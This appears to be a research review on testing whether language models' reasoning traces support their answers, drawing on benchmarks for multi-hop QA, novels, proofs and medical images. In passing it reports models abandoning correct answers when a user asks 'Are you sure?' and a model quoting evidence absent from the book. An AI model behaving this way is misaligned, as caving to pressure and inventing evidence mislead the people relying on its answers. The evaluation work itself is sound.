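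The table shows how often the two annotators agreed. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 when the annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

| Judgement | Same label | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness of a step | 95.1% | 0.73 |
| Soundness of all steps in a trace | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| Alignment | 97.1% | 0.74 |
| Closure | 97.7% | 0.80 |
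| Correctness of the answer | 99.7% | 0.99 |

The percentages look better than the alphas because about 90% of the step labels were "sound", so two annotators would often agree by chance. When one annotator called a step unsound, the other agreed only about 75% of the time. The two also disagreed on whether roughly 260 whole traces were sound. A seventh annotator settled all disagreements, so the final counts depend a good deal on one person's judgment.

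### Right answers with failed traces

The models answered 81.4% of the questions correctly, but only 73.7% of their traces were reliable. So at least 200 of the correct answers (9.5%) came with a trace that failed a check.

The published counts show what went wrong in those 200 cases. The screeners kept only questions with one supported answer, so a reliable trace should always come with a right answer. If all 1,914 reliable traces did, the responses divide as follows.

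| Trace | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every check | 1,914 | 0 | 1,914 |
| Has an unsupported step, but is aligned and closed | 172 | 199 | 371 |
| Has only sound steps, but fails alignment or closure | 13 | 132 | 145 |
| Has an unsupported step and fails alignment or closure | 15 | 153 | 168 |
| All | 2,114 | 484 | 2,598 |

Of the 200 failed traces, 172 failed only because of unsupported steps, and the other 28 failed alignment or closure. The final answer was correct in 35% of traces with an unsupported step and in 9% of traces that failed alignment or closure.

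The local-global gap therefore matters less to testers than Chu and colleagues suggest. A tester with reference answers will already catch 132 of the 145 cases because their answers are wrong. If the tester also checked each step against the evidence, only 13 failures in 2,598 responses would go undetected. The gap matters far more to a user without a reference answer, who might find support for every step and accept one of those 132 wrong answers.

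The 172 may overstate the number of right answers that depended on an unsupported claim. A trace fails if even one step is unsupported, whether or not the answer depends on that step, and an unsupported claim may be true. If a model wrote that Nabbes attended Exeter College "in Oxford", and the text never mentioned Oxford, the trace would fail because of a true and harmless remark. Still, a model that supplies facts from memory is not relying on the text alone, and a reading test should record that.

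The 9.5% also depends heavily on the mix of questions, because the rate differs widely between datasets. Combining the human labels with automatic ones that Chu and colleagues report separately gives rough estimates of the share of right answers with a failed trace: about 2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 6% on HotpotQA and 29% on MuSiQue. A typical MuSiQue question comes with 17 irrelevant passages and about 1,700 words of text, compared with six irrelevant passages and 470 words for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

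The share also varied by model. Based on the automatic labels, which were slightly stricter than the human ones, it was about 6% for Qwen3-32B, 12% for Qwen3-8B and 17% for Ministral-3-8B. Stronger models may do better still on these questions, but the problem can return on harder ones, as it did in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues.

### Errors that cancel out

The annotators found 936 unsupported steps and recorded the main reason for each. In 391 the model stated a fact that the evidence didn't support, and in 249 it misjudged what the evidence covered, for example by claiming that the text didn't contain enough information to answer the question when it did. Another 196 were invalid inferences, and 100 were mistakes in calculating, comparing or applying a condition.

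A mistake of the last kind may not affect the final answer. In *LogiNumSynth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated puzzles from invented facts and rules, so that a program could derive every correct step. In one puzzle, a rule gives a value of 4 × 6,475 − 67 + 80, which is 25,913. The model wrote 26,047, the result of adding 67 instead of subtracting it. The final rule takes the smaller of two numbers. One is −69, and the other is 88 times the earlier value, minus 96, which is over two million with either 25,913 or 26,047. The model therefore reached the correct answer, −69, which would follow from any positive whole number in place of 25,913.

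The model got full marks for its answer but only 0.6 for process accuracy, the average share of intermediate conclusions that are correct. The puzzle has five such conclusions, and the model apparently lost credit for both the miscalculation and the final step that used it. In Chu and colleagues' terms, the trace was aligned and closed but not locally sound. Liu and colleagues also found cases where models reached the right answer after misapplying or omitting a rule, confusing two entities, or reversing a relationship.

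On the hardest of the four main sets of puzzles, GPT-5 mini had an answer accuracy of 94.4% and a process accuracy of 79.7%. If every right answer had come with a perfect process, process accuracy would have been at least 94.4%, so at least about 16% of the right answers must have lost marks for process.

But a model can lose marks even when its reasoning is sound. Qwen3-32B got 72.2% of the answers right on the same puzzles, but its process accuracy was only 13.5%. Some answers have eight digits, so the model can't have guessed most of them. The scoring requires a summary that lists every fact and rule behind each step, and a smaller model then extracts the steps from the output. Much of the gap between the two scores probably comes from incomplete summaries or faulty extraction.

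### Correct chains with wrong answers

The film example is one of 69 responses in which every step was sound and the trace established the reference answer, but the model submitted a different answer.

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, produced the same failure with artificial logic problems. They defined operators that combine two true-or-false values and gave some of them invented names. ZENT, for example, gives "true" when exactly one input is true. They then asked models to work through chains of these operators. On chains of seven, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong, and in all 31 it worked through every step correctly before giving the wrong answer. When the researchers showed it those written steps in new conversations, it read off the right value every time.

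In a second run of 300 problems, the model made 34 errors. A program confirmed that in all 34, the chain ended in "true" and the model then answered "false". Rao and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on "false" when uncertainty builds up over a long chain. That explanation fits the second run but not the results with eight operators, where the model got only 5 of 450 wrong. Instructing the model to look up each step in the operator's table removed all the errors.

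Pressure from a user can also lead a model to give an answer that contradicts its trace. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, had models answer a question and then challenged them up to eight times without offering any new evidence. On a multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, Qwen3-32B chose the right option, between two folds at the back of the mouth. After the user asked "Are you sure?", it reached the same conclusion in its trace but submitted "at all three sites".

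Li and colleagues examined the point where Qwen3-32B first abandoned a right answer. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the trace still reached the right answer in about 50% of these cases with thinking mode on, compared with 13% and 15% with it off. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer.

That is true of the proportions, but thinking also made the model much less likely to abandon its answer. On the general-knowledge set, it did so 12% of the time with thinking on and 30% with thinking off. Multiplying these rates by the shares above shows that the model abandoned its answer despite a correct trace roughly 6% of the time with thinking on and 4% with it off. Cases in which the trace also no longer reached the right answer fell from about 26% with thinking off to 6% with it on. The main effect of thinking was therefore to make the trace more likely to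 still reach the right answer.

In these examples, the trace contains a good argument, but the answer doesn't follow from it. Other traces contain no argument for the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that, on counting problems, the number didn't follow from the visible reasoning in 434 of 697 wrong answers. Among 80 right answers to problems above the models' estimated capacity, 30 had traces with no actual count. Failures of closure behind right answers were rare in Chu and colleagues' study, but they may be common when a task requires more work than the model writes down.

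### Why evidence checkers miss these failures

Chu and colleagues tested three existing tools that check a model's claims against the evidence. RAGAS and VeriScore split a response into separate claims and report the share that the evidence supports. AlignScore rates how well the evidence supports each step and averages the ratings. Chu and colleagues also tested two judges that don't receive the evidence. The alignment judge receives only the question and the trace, and the closure judge also receives the answer.

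Each checker gives a score, so the researchers chose a threshold below which a response counts as a failure. They set it so that no checker wrongly flagged more than 5% of the reliable traces. The table shows the percentage of failures that each checker then caught.

| Checker | All 145 local-global gaps | Wrong target (51) | Right conclusion, different answer (69) | Unsupported step (539) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
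| RAGAS | 11.0 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 40.8 |
| VeriScore | 9.7 | 11.8 | 10.1 | 39.5 |
| AlignScore | 6.2 | 3.9 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Alignment judge | 42.1 | 66.7 | 17.4 | 51.8 |
| Closure judge | 42.8 | 13.7 | 56.5 | 13.7 |

The film example shows why the evidence checkers do so badly. If RAGAS counted the response's five steps as supported claims and its answer as one unsupported claim, the response would score 5/6, or 0.83. Reliable traces averaged only 0.92, because RAGAS sometimes rejects claims that the evidence supports. A threshold strict enough to catch the film response would also flag many reliable ones. AlignScore isn't given the submitted answer, so it could catch the film response only by accident.

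So averaging is part of the problem, and a checker that weighted the final answer separately might do better. It would still have trouble when the model pursues the wrong target, because the evidence may support everything the model wrote.

The two new judges are better, but each still misses more than half of the gaps. In this sample, a 5% false alarm rate means wrongly flagging up to 95 reliable traces to find about 60 gaps. The alignment judge caught more traces with unsupported steps than any evidence checker, although it is not given the evidence. About a quarter of those traces were also off target, which can explain at most half of the ones it caught. The judge must also be responding to something besides alignment, perhaps to traces in which the model wrongly gives up for lack of evidence.

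GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model with fuller instructions (the annotators' guidelines), did much better, finding 126 of the 145 gaps and wrongly reporting 11 others. It also judged whether the answers were correct, so it may have seen the reference answers, which a user would not have. It was less reliable on a later sample of 360 responses from models the team had fine-tuned, missing 14 of the 35 traces that people considered locally unsound.

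### Longer traces

The rule that every step must be sound suits short, orderly arguments. Chu and colleagues asked for numbered steps, limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and turned off the thinking mode of the two Qwen models. Reasoning models normally write much longer traces in which they try an idea, find a mistake and start again. A model might first write that Nabbes studied at Cambridge, then reread the text and correct this to Exeter College. The trace would fail because of the earlier mistake, even though its final argument could be complete.

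In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mistakes affect the final answer. They split 1,260 traces into short steps and mapped which earlier steps each one built on. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% were used in reaching a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A strict test of local soundness would therefore fail many long traces for mistakes that the final answer didn't depend on.

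One fix is to judge only the steps the answer depends on, which requires identifying those steps first. Lee and colleagues used language models for most of this work, and the best model agreed only moderately well with human annotators, with an F1 of 0.65 for the connections between steps. Errors in these connections could lead an evaluation to overlook a mistake that affected the answer or count one that didn't.

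The 9.5% figure therefore applies to fairly small models that write short traces and are given all the necessary evidence. Having to search for the evidence would add more chances for error. Thinking mode could raise or lower the figure, since a model that checks its own work may correct an unsupported step, but a longer trace has more steps that can fail.

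## Testing comprehension of whole books

Chu and colleagues gave their models every passage they needed, usually no more than about 1,700 words in total. A novel can exceed 100,000 words, and the explanation for something in the last chapter may be spread across the whole book. This makes testing harder, because a good question must depend on much of the book, and whoever judges the model's reasons must know the book well.

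### Why planted facts are not enough

Developers often test models on long inputs with a "needle in a haystack" test. They insert one sentence into a long text and ask a question that only this sentence answers. The model needs just that sentence, so the test measures search and local comprehension. The sentence is also unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to spot. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) note in *One Thousand and One Pairs* that GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on a standard test of this kind with 128,000 tokens of text. A later version scored only 40% on their own questions about novels, where guessing would get 25%.

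Making the planted sentence harder to find doesn't make the test global. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hide a statement that a man called Stuart has been vegan for years, then ask which character can't eat brandade. The model can't find the statement by matching words, because it has to know that brandade contains fish. But once it has found the statement, it can answer without the rest of the book.

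A question that tests global comprehension needs evidence from several parts of the book, and neither a plot summary nor one well-chosen passage should be enough to answer it. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung et al., 2025) suggests a way to check whether one passage is enough. GPT-4o was given the 20 passages most relevant to a question and its answer, and then only the most useful of the 20. On the multiple-choice questions about novels in ∞Bench, a widely used test, accuracy was 85% with 20 passages and 84% with one. On DetectiveQA, which asks about detective novels, it fell from 73% to 55%, so those questions depended much more on combining passages.

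### Judging an invented past

PRELUDE tests whether a model can tell if an invented episode from a character's earlier life fits the novel. It has 795 items from 13 books, including *Rebecca*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the episodes. Four annotators, each working on books they had read several times, spent about ten minutes per item and labelled 434 episodes consistent and 361 contradictory.

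Sometimes a single sentence in a book is enough to contradict an episode. If an episode says that Eustace Scrubb from the Narnia books was born in London, the sentence that gives his birthplace as Cambridge rules it out. Other contradictions depend on the whole story. In one episode, Faria, the learned priest in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, goes to Goa and secretly studies an ancient Indian medical text, which makes him an expert on poisons. No single sentence in the novel rules this out, but the annotators rejected it because Faria never shows any such expertise.

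The labels can be hard to tell apart. In another episode, Faria enters the University of Bologna at 12 and deciphers an alchemist's manuscript. The novel mentions neither event, but the item counts as consistent because both suit a learned man. One reason given for rejecting the Goa episode is that Faria doesn't speak Hindi, but the text he supposedly studied, the *Charaka Samhita*, is in Sanskrit. The annotators agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.78 (kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement).

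Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the items need evidence from more than one place. This matches the share of items that aren't local contradictions (701 of 795), so the figure seems to include every consistent item. Including them is defensible, because a reader can't be sure an episode fits without considering the whole book, but a model can also accept an episode because it detected nothing wrong. Among the contradictions, 74% are global, and some of these concern only style. In one episode, a general in a largely realistic historical novel learns magic, which a reader could probably reject after a few chapters.

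### Right answers without valid reasons

Yu and colleagues had three new participants answer 100 of the items, from books they knew, and ran the models on the same 100. They then checked whether the reasoning was valid in the explanations from people and from some of the best runs. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how often each system was right when it had no valid reasoning.

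| System | What it could consult | Right answer | Right answer with valid reasoning | Right when reasoning failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | The book | 82% | 79% | 3 of 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 68.7% | 43% | 26 of 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Nothing | 65.0% | 47% | 18 of 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Excerpts | 66.0% | 47% | 19 of 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Excerpts | 66.3% | 47% | 19 of 53 |
| Qwen3-235B | Excerpts | 64.0% | 45% | 19 of 55 |
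| OpenAI's Deep Research | The web | 63% | 51% | 12 of 49 |

One example of a right answer with a bad reason involves an invented episode about Taishi Ci, a warrior in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. He rescues Wu Anguo, a gate captain of Beihai, who gives him a treatise on military strategy. The annotators rejected the episode because the novel portrays both men as fighters and never as strategists. The model also rejected it, but its reason was that Wu Anguo appears only at the battle of Hulao Pass and so had no post in Beihai. In fact, he fought there as a representative of Beihai's forces.

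No model in this study read a whole book. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.7% came from runs that gave it only the episode, the instructions and a few worked examples, so it was relying on what it remembered of the novels. Other runs added 40 excerpts totaling about 20,000 tokens, a small part of most of these books. On the full set of 795 items, the excerpts raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 57.8 to 62.9 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65.1 to 60.7.

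Yu and colleagues argue that inventing new episodes reduces the benefit of memorisation. The new episodes prevent a model from recalling the answer, but it can still recall the book. A model that learned a famous novel well in training may still show global comprehension of it, but PRELUDE's results can't show how well it would understand a novel it hadn't seen before. The results may also understate what models can do with the full text. In their tests on novels, Du and colleagues found that supplying the whole book could work much better than supplying excerpts.

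### How much of the gap is guessing

A model that has to answer "consistent" or "contradict" will often be right by luck. If it reasons validly on a share *v* of the items and tosses a coin on the rest, then

expected accuracy = *v* + (1 − *v*) ÷ 2

Gemini 2.5 Pro's *v* of 43% gives an expected score of 71.5%, slightly more than the 68.7% it scored. Of its 57 answers without valid reasoning, 26 were right, which is about as many as coin flips would produce. The correct figure is probably 27, because Yu and colleagues checked the reasoning only in the most accurate of three runs, and the published average and spread imply that this run had 70 right answers.

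When their reasoning failed, the other systems were right less often than random guessing would be. Any system whose reasoning fails on half the items but must still answer yes or no will have a gap between correct answers and sound reasoning. The gap therefore isn't evidence that models have a hidden shortcut to the right answer. People had a small gap mainly because their reasoning rarely failed.

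Gemini trailed people by 13 points when only the answers were scored, but by 36 points when the reasoning also had to be valid, so the yes-or-no format hid most of the difference.

Gemini didn't answer at random, though. Its F1 scores imply that about 52 of its 69 right answers were to contradictory items, so a model that called every item a contradiction would have scored at least 52%. A model inclined to find fault with any invented episode will often be right even if the fault it names is imaginary. Yu and colleagues noticed this hypercritical reasoning when models were given excerpts.

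Deep Research lost the least when Yu and colleagues counted reasoning, and they also suggest that this is because it combines a strong reasoning model with reflection. The evidence for this is weak. With 100 items, each reasoning figure could be off by about 10 percentage points by chance, so 51% is hard to distinguish from 47% or even 43%. They also don't report how often two people would agree on whether an explanation was valid.

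Test designers can reduce the effect of luck without reading the model's explanations. Gemini's reasoning failed on 57 of every 100 items. Guessing on those items would produce about 28 right answers with two options, about 14 with four, and almost none if the model had to write its own answer. Designers can also keep the yes-or-no format but ask about two versions of the same detail, such as Eustace's birth in London and in Cambridge, and give credit only if the model judges both correctly.

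### Paired claims in NoCha

Karpinska and colleagues had already used this approach in NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs of true and false claims about 67 books. People who had read the books wrote the claims. To limit how much the models could remember, the researchers chose books published in 2023 or 2024 in all but four cases. One pair on NoCha's website is about whether Nusis, a character in the novel *The Tainted Cup*, can work out what type of portal a key from a wooden chest opens. The true claim is that she can't, and the "key" is really a cure for poisoning.

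Each model received the whole book and one claim at a time, and had to explain its decision before answering. One model rejected the true claim about Nusis, saying that the key didn't come from that chest. It didn't raise this objection when it judged the false claim. Scoring the claims separately would have given it credit for rejecting the false one.

GPT-4o did best, with 55.8% of pairs correct. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%, while every open-weight model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. In the published counts, GPT-4o judged 617 pairs and got both claims right in 344. In 258 it gave both claims the same label, so it was right about exactly one. It got both wrong in only 15. If it had guessed randomly on each claim in the pairs it didn't understand, it would have got both right about as often as both wrong, so such guessing explains only about 15 of the 344.

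The 97% figure for human readers isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 55.8%, because the first measures accuracy on single claims and the second on pairs. For each of six books, one new reader checked the claims, and together these readers agreed with the original labels on 148 of 152. GPT-4o got about 77% of single claims right. The readers would have scored about 95% on pairs if their four disagreements fell in different pairs. The gap is large on either measure, but comparing 97% with 55.8% exaggerates it.

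Three members of the team also checked the models' explanations for claims about seven books that the three had read. When a model labeled a claim correctly, the explanation still contained an error 17% of the time for Claude 3 Opus, 22% for GPT-4o, 28% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 45% for GPT-4 Turbo and 66% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each rate is based on only 41 to 77 correct labels.

The errors also differed in seriousness. Claude 3 Opus gave the correct answer that two characters had the same dream but named the wrong people as their rescuers, a detail the claim didn't depend on. GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who helped dispose of a body, but the quotation it gave as evidence, about a man grabbing the narrator by the neck, appears nowhere in the book.

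NoCha also allows a cleaner comparison of local and global questions than SCOP, because the task and the scoring stay the same. Annotators judged how much of the book a reader needs for 121 of the pairs. The six proprietary models averaged 59.8% on pairs that needed only one or two sentences, 47.6% on those that needed a longer passage, and 41.6% on those that needed the whole book. This decline is much smaller than SCOP's, and the 59.8% comes from only 15 pairs. Even those 15 pairs were far harder for the models than finding a planted sentence.

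Four of the books were collections of short stories, so Karpinska and colleagues could test the same claims while changing only the amount of text. When Claude 3 Opus received a whole collection instead of the one relevant story, its accuracy on pairs fell by as much as 44.5 points. The Gemini models were much less affected. So irrelevant text can cause errors even when judging a claim requires only one story.

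Recent books may also end up in the training data of later models. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o could correctly judge 80% of the claims in NoCha's public sample without the text. But that sample covers classic novels, which models were always likely to know, and the claims about newer books remain private.

### More facts and longer texts

In *NovelHopQA*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied the number of facts a question needs independently of the length of the text. They selected paragraphs from 83 out-of-copyright novels and had GPT-4o write questions that each draw on one to four of them. Each paragraph counts as a hop. They then tested seven models, including o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on excerpts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens that contained all the necessary paragraphs. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

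| Text supplied | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the necessary paragraphs | 94.2% | 93.8% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| 64,000 tokens | 86.4% | 79.5% | 77.1% | 73.8% |
| 96,000 tokens | 83.5% | 76.5% | 74.7% | 71.9% |
| 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 73.5% | 72.0% | 68.9% |

In Gupta and colleagues' tests, going from one hop to four lowered the models' scores by only one point when they had just the necessary paragraphs, but by about 13 points in the longer texts. The models could combine the facts once they had them, so the main difficulty must have been finding the paragraphs or keeping track of them. Before the tests on long texts, the researchers also discarded every question that any model had missed with only the paragraphs, which strengthens this explanation. They nevertheless conclude that reasoning over several hops remains a core challenge.

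Some of the four-hop questions may not need all four paragraphs. A model that found each paragraph independently 86% of the time would find all four only 56% of the time, but the average score at 64,000 tokens was 74%. Human validators judged that about 95% of the questions needed the stated number of hops, but a model might still find related paragraphs together or work out an answer from three of the four.

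Even the hardest questions concern only four paragraphs, far fewer than a reader needs to understand a character's motives. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the accuracy figures don't show whether the models had valid reasons for what they answered.

Fiction.liveBench instead varies length by using the same questions for full and shortened versions of stories. According to Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a site where writers share and discuss their work, and the shortened versions preserve the key details. A lower score on the full versions can therefore be due to the extra text, though shortening a story may also make the important details more prominent.

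### Noticing that a story is incoherent

A reader who understands a whole story should notice when one part contradicts another. De Langis and colleagues tested this ability with short stories, but it matters for books too. Besides the ratings described earlier, they asked six open models whether each story was coherent. The models' answers distinguished coherent from incoherent versions with 52% to 77% accuracy, compared with 80% to 96% for the probes on their internal states at the contradictory sentence.

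By the end of the story, the probes' accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 82%. This might explain why the models' answers were worse than their internal signals, since the models gave their judgements after reading the whole story. Llama 3.1 70B, which separated the stories best in its answers, also had one of the two highest probe accuracies at the end. But a model can use its internal states for earlier words, so the information may have been available even though the probe couldn't detect it in the state for the last word.

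Written reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, scored 74%, while another reasoning model scored 52%, close to chance. Some reasoning traces contained made-up contradictions. One from Qwen3-8B described it as odd that a character called Bill exercised before and after his walks.

De Langis and colleagues also argue that models are more sensitive to events that clash with their setting, such as a man wearing old jeans to a formal restaurant, than to events that clash with what the story says about a character, such as a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger. A model can recognise the first kind from general knowledge, but to recognise the second it must remember that the customer is vegetarian. The probes were indeed generally more accurate on clashes with the setting.

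Their other evidence, based on perplexity, is less convincing. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Contradictions raised it by a larger absolute amount in the stories about settings, but the critical sentences in those stories were already less predictable. The proportional rise was similar for both types of story, roughly 1.5 to 2.2 times. The comparison with people is also incomplete. Readers spent about the same time on both types of sentence, but the averages don't show how much contradictions slowed them down.

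Models can also introduce contradictions when they summarize or write stories. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) detected plot holes over 50% more often in model-written summaries than in human-written stories, and over 100% more often in new stories written by models.

### Results from 2026

Tests with planted facts show progress most clearly. Banerjee and colleagues asked models to answer questions about texts of up to a million characters and to cite the lines that supported each answer. In one version, they planted two sentences, one about a character's diet and one stating a fact about the food. Gemini 3 Flash cited each sentence more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5 cited each at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the diet 65% of the time and the one about the food only 21% of the time.

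Some of those missing citations may be harmless. A model that learned in training that brandade contains fish doesn't need the book to state it. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also planted second sentences that contradict general knowledge, so that a model had to rely on the text. On this version, the share of right answers from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, fell from 79% to 72%. The share that were right and had the correct evidence fell from 73% to 70%, so almost all of its remaining right answers were properly supported. The Sonnet models did much worse on this version, particularly when they had to cite the evidence. Some models now cite the correct evidence for nearly all their right answers, but only on a task that needs one or two sentences from the book.

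Results on questions about the books themselves are harder to interpret. In *ClueWeaver*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Haiku 4.5 got 64.9% on NoCha and GPT-5 nano got 60.4%. These appear to be scores for single claims, where guessing would get 50%, so they don't show an improvement on GPT-4o, which got 55.8% of pairs right in 2024. Both models are also small and cheap. In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues tested seven models on plot summaries and other aspects of novels, and found that none kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens.

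*Attention Flows* (2026) compares summaries of novels by models and by people, and finds that the two systematically reflect different parts of a book. These differences may reveal something about how models read, but a summary that differs from a human one isn't necessarily wrong. Tests based on mystery novels could offer more direct evidence, since a detective has to justify the solution. But *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) points out that these tests mostly score the final conclusion and don't require models to select the sentences that support it.

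None of these studies repeats PRELUDE's comparison of answers with human judgements of the reasoning, so we can't tell from them whether that gap has narrowed. A newer model could have a smaller gap just because it gets more items right and so has fewer left to guess. A better measure of progress would be the share of items with both a right answer and valid reasoning, which was 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 79% for people.

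## Grading reasoning with human experts and with models

Yu and colleagues could compare right answers with valid reasoning only because people who knew the novels read the explanations. Such grading is slow, and its results depend on the graders and their rules. Mathematicians have graded many proofs this way, in which the written solution should contain the whole argument.

### How experts grade a solution

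*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 solutions by six models to 1,010 competition problems. The 13 human judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. For each proof, the judge saw the problem, any official solution, and the proof without the model's name. The judge then marked the proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason, but could also abstain or record doubt.

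Under the rubric, a proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points available in a competition. Judges could forgive a small calculation error or a skipped step that follows easily, but not a pattern that the model had generalised from a few cases or a theorem that nobody could quickly find online. Four judges tried the instructions on about 300 proofs, and the team then revised the unclear parts.

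About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues use this to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This gives a *p* of about 5%. The true figure is probably higher, because two judges can miss the same subtle error and agree on the wrong label. This must happen sometimes, since most of the disagreements arose because one judge had missed an error.

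Agreement is lower when experts grade on a scale. For *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians wrote 77 research-level problems and graded models' solutions to their own problems from 0 to 3, again without knowing which model had written each solution. When several people graded the same solution, they gave the same score 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time.

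Expert grading also takes a lot of time. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had 48 experts grade five models' proofs for 272 university-level problems, which took over 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The graders were instructed to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different approach from the reference solution. This takes more work than comparing a solution with a template.

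### Right answers without valid proofs

Most competition proofs have no short final answer to compare with the argument. Dekoninck and colleagues took 112 problems that have one, kept the solutions with the right answer, and had judges grade the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy, but o3's proofs were much worse, and only 59.5% of its correct answers came with a correct proof.

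It isn't entirely clear whether that is a share of o3's correct answers or of all its answers. Dekoninck and colleagues also put o3's loss at almost 30%, which fits a share of all answers better. Depending on which is meant, 30% to 40% of o3's correct answers had no valid proof, compared with roughly 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This difference did not show in answer accuracy.

One of DeepSeek-R1's proofs reaches a true conclusion through a false step. The model had to prove that a certain sum is at least 2. It showed that the sum is at least 3 − *S*/3, where *S* is another sum, and that *S* is at least 3. But a larger *S* makes 3 − *S*/3 smaller, so this expression is at most 2, and the two bounds don't prove the inequality. The model wrote "at least 2" anyway. Because the inequality is true, a reader who checked only the conclusion would miss the error.

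A failed proof doesn't always mean that the model lacked a good argument, because the model may have left out steps it could have supplied. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave a right answer with a complete justification. When they strongly insisted on brevity in the prompt, the median model's rate fell by 10.9 percentage points, because models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. Some of o3's loss could also come from leaving out steps it could have supplied, although it had been told to explain every step.

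Schmitt and colleagues compared proofs with short answers on research-level mathematics problems. For 40 of the problems, the model wrote a full solution and then answered short-answer follow-up questions. The two scores had a correlation of 0.51, so the short-answer scores accounted for only about 26% of the variation in proof scores. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the short answers but gave a complete proof for an estimated 49% of problems. The 49% figure covers a larger set of 62 problems and includes statistical estimates for some missing grades.

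Disagreement between graders weakens the correlation, so it would be higher if the proof grades were more consistent. The follow-up questions also require less than the main problem. For example, one problem requires a closed formula for the number of graphs of a certain type, while its follow-ups require only particular values. A model that found only a formula with a long sum lost a point on the main problem but could still calculate those values.

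The graders found that a typical mistake was a single simplifying assumption or false claim, which the model presented confidently, perhaps as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same shortcut, so agreement between several models is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Flawed reasons in medical image questions

An older study, *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap in medicine. It tested GPT-4V, an early model that could process images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. In three separate sections, the model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and reason to an answer. Physicians from nine specialties marked each section as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

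GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up. But 35.5% of its right answers had a flaw in at least one section of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of these right answers, the reasoning in 12.4%, and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

Some of these flaws matter more than others. In one case the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis with several pieces of evidence, but didn't recognise that two lesions, photographed from different angles, had the same cause. In another it picked the right condition without a sound reason for excluding a similar one. The second failure is more serious because the model had no good grounds for preferring its answer.

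The 27.2% is also the least reliable of the three figures. Jin and colleagues had a second physician grade 34 cases, and agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for reasoning but only 0.47 for image descriptions. The physicians also saw the official answer and explanation before grading, which may have helped them find errors or made them more forgiving when the model was right. Physicians who had answered more of their specialty's questions correctly also tended to find more flaws, which suggests that less expert graders missed some.

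Jin and colleagues tested the model in October 2023 and March 2024 and didn't grade the physicians' own explanations, so the study can't show how current models compare with doctors. It is useful mainly as an early demonstration that a model can be as accurate as experts and still make mistakes in the reasons it gives.

### Whether the gap shrinks in stronger models

The best evidence that stronger models have a smaller gap comes from a task with a simple formal language. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on 300 short proofs in propositional logic, half of them correct. Each model had to say whether a proof was correct and, if not, identify its first error. A program checked the replies, so the grading didn't depend on anyone's judgement. The last column of the table is calculated from the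 published scores.

| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and right error | Right verdicts that failed on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% | 3% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 65% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% | 27% |
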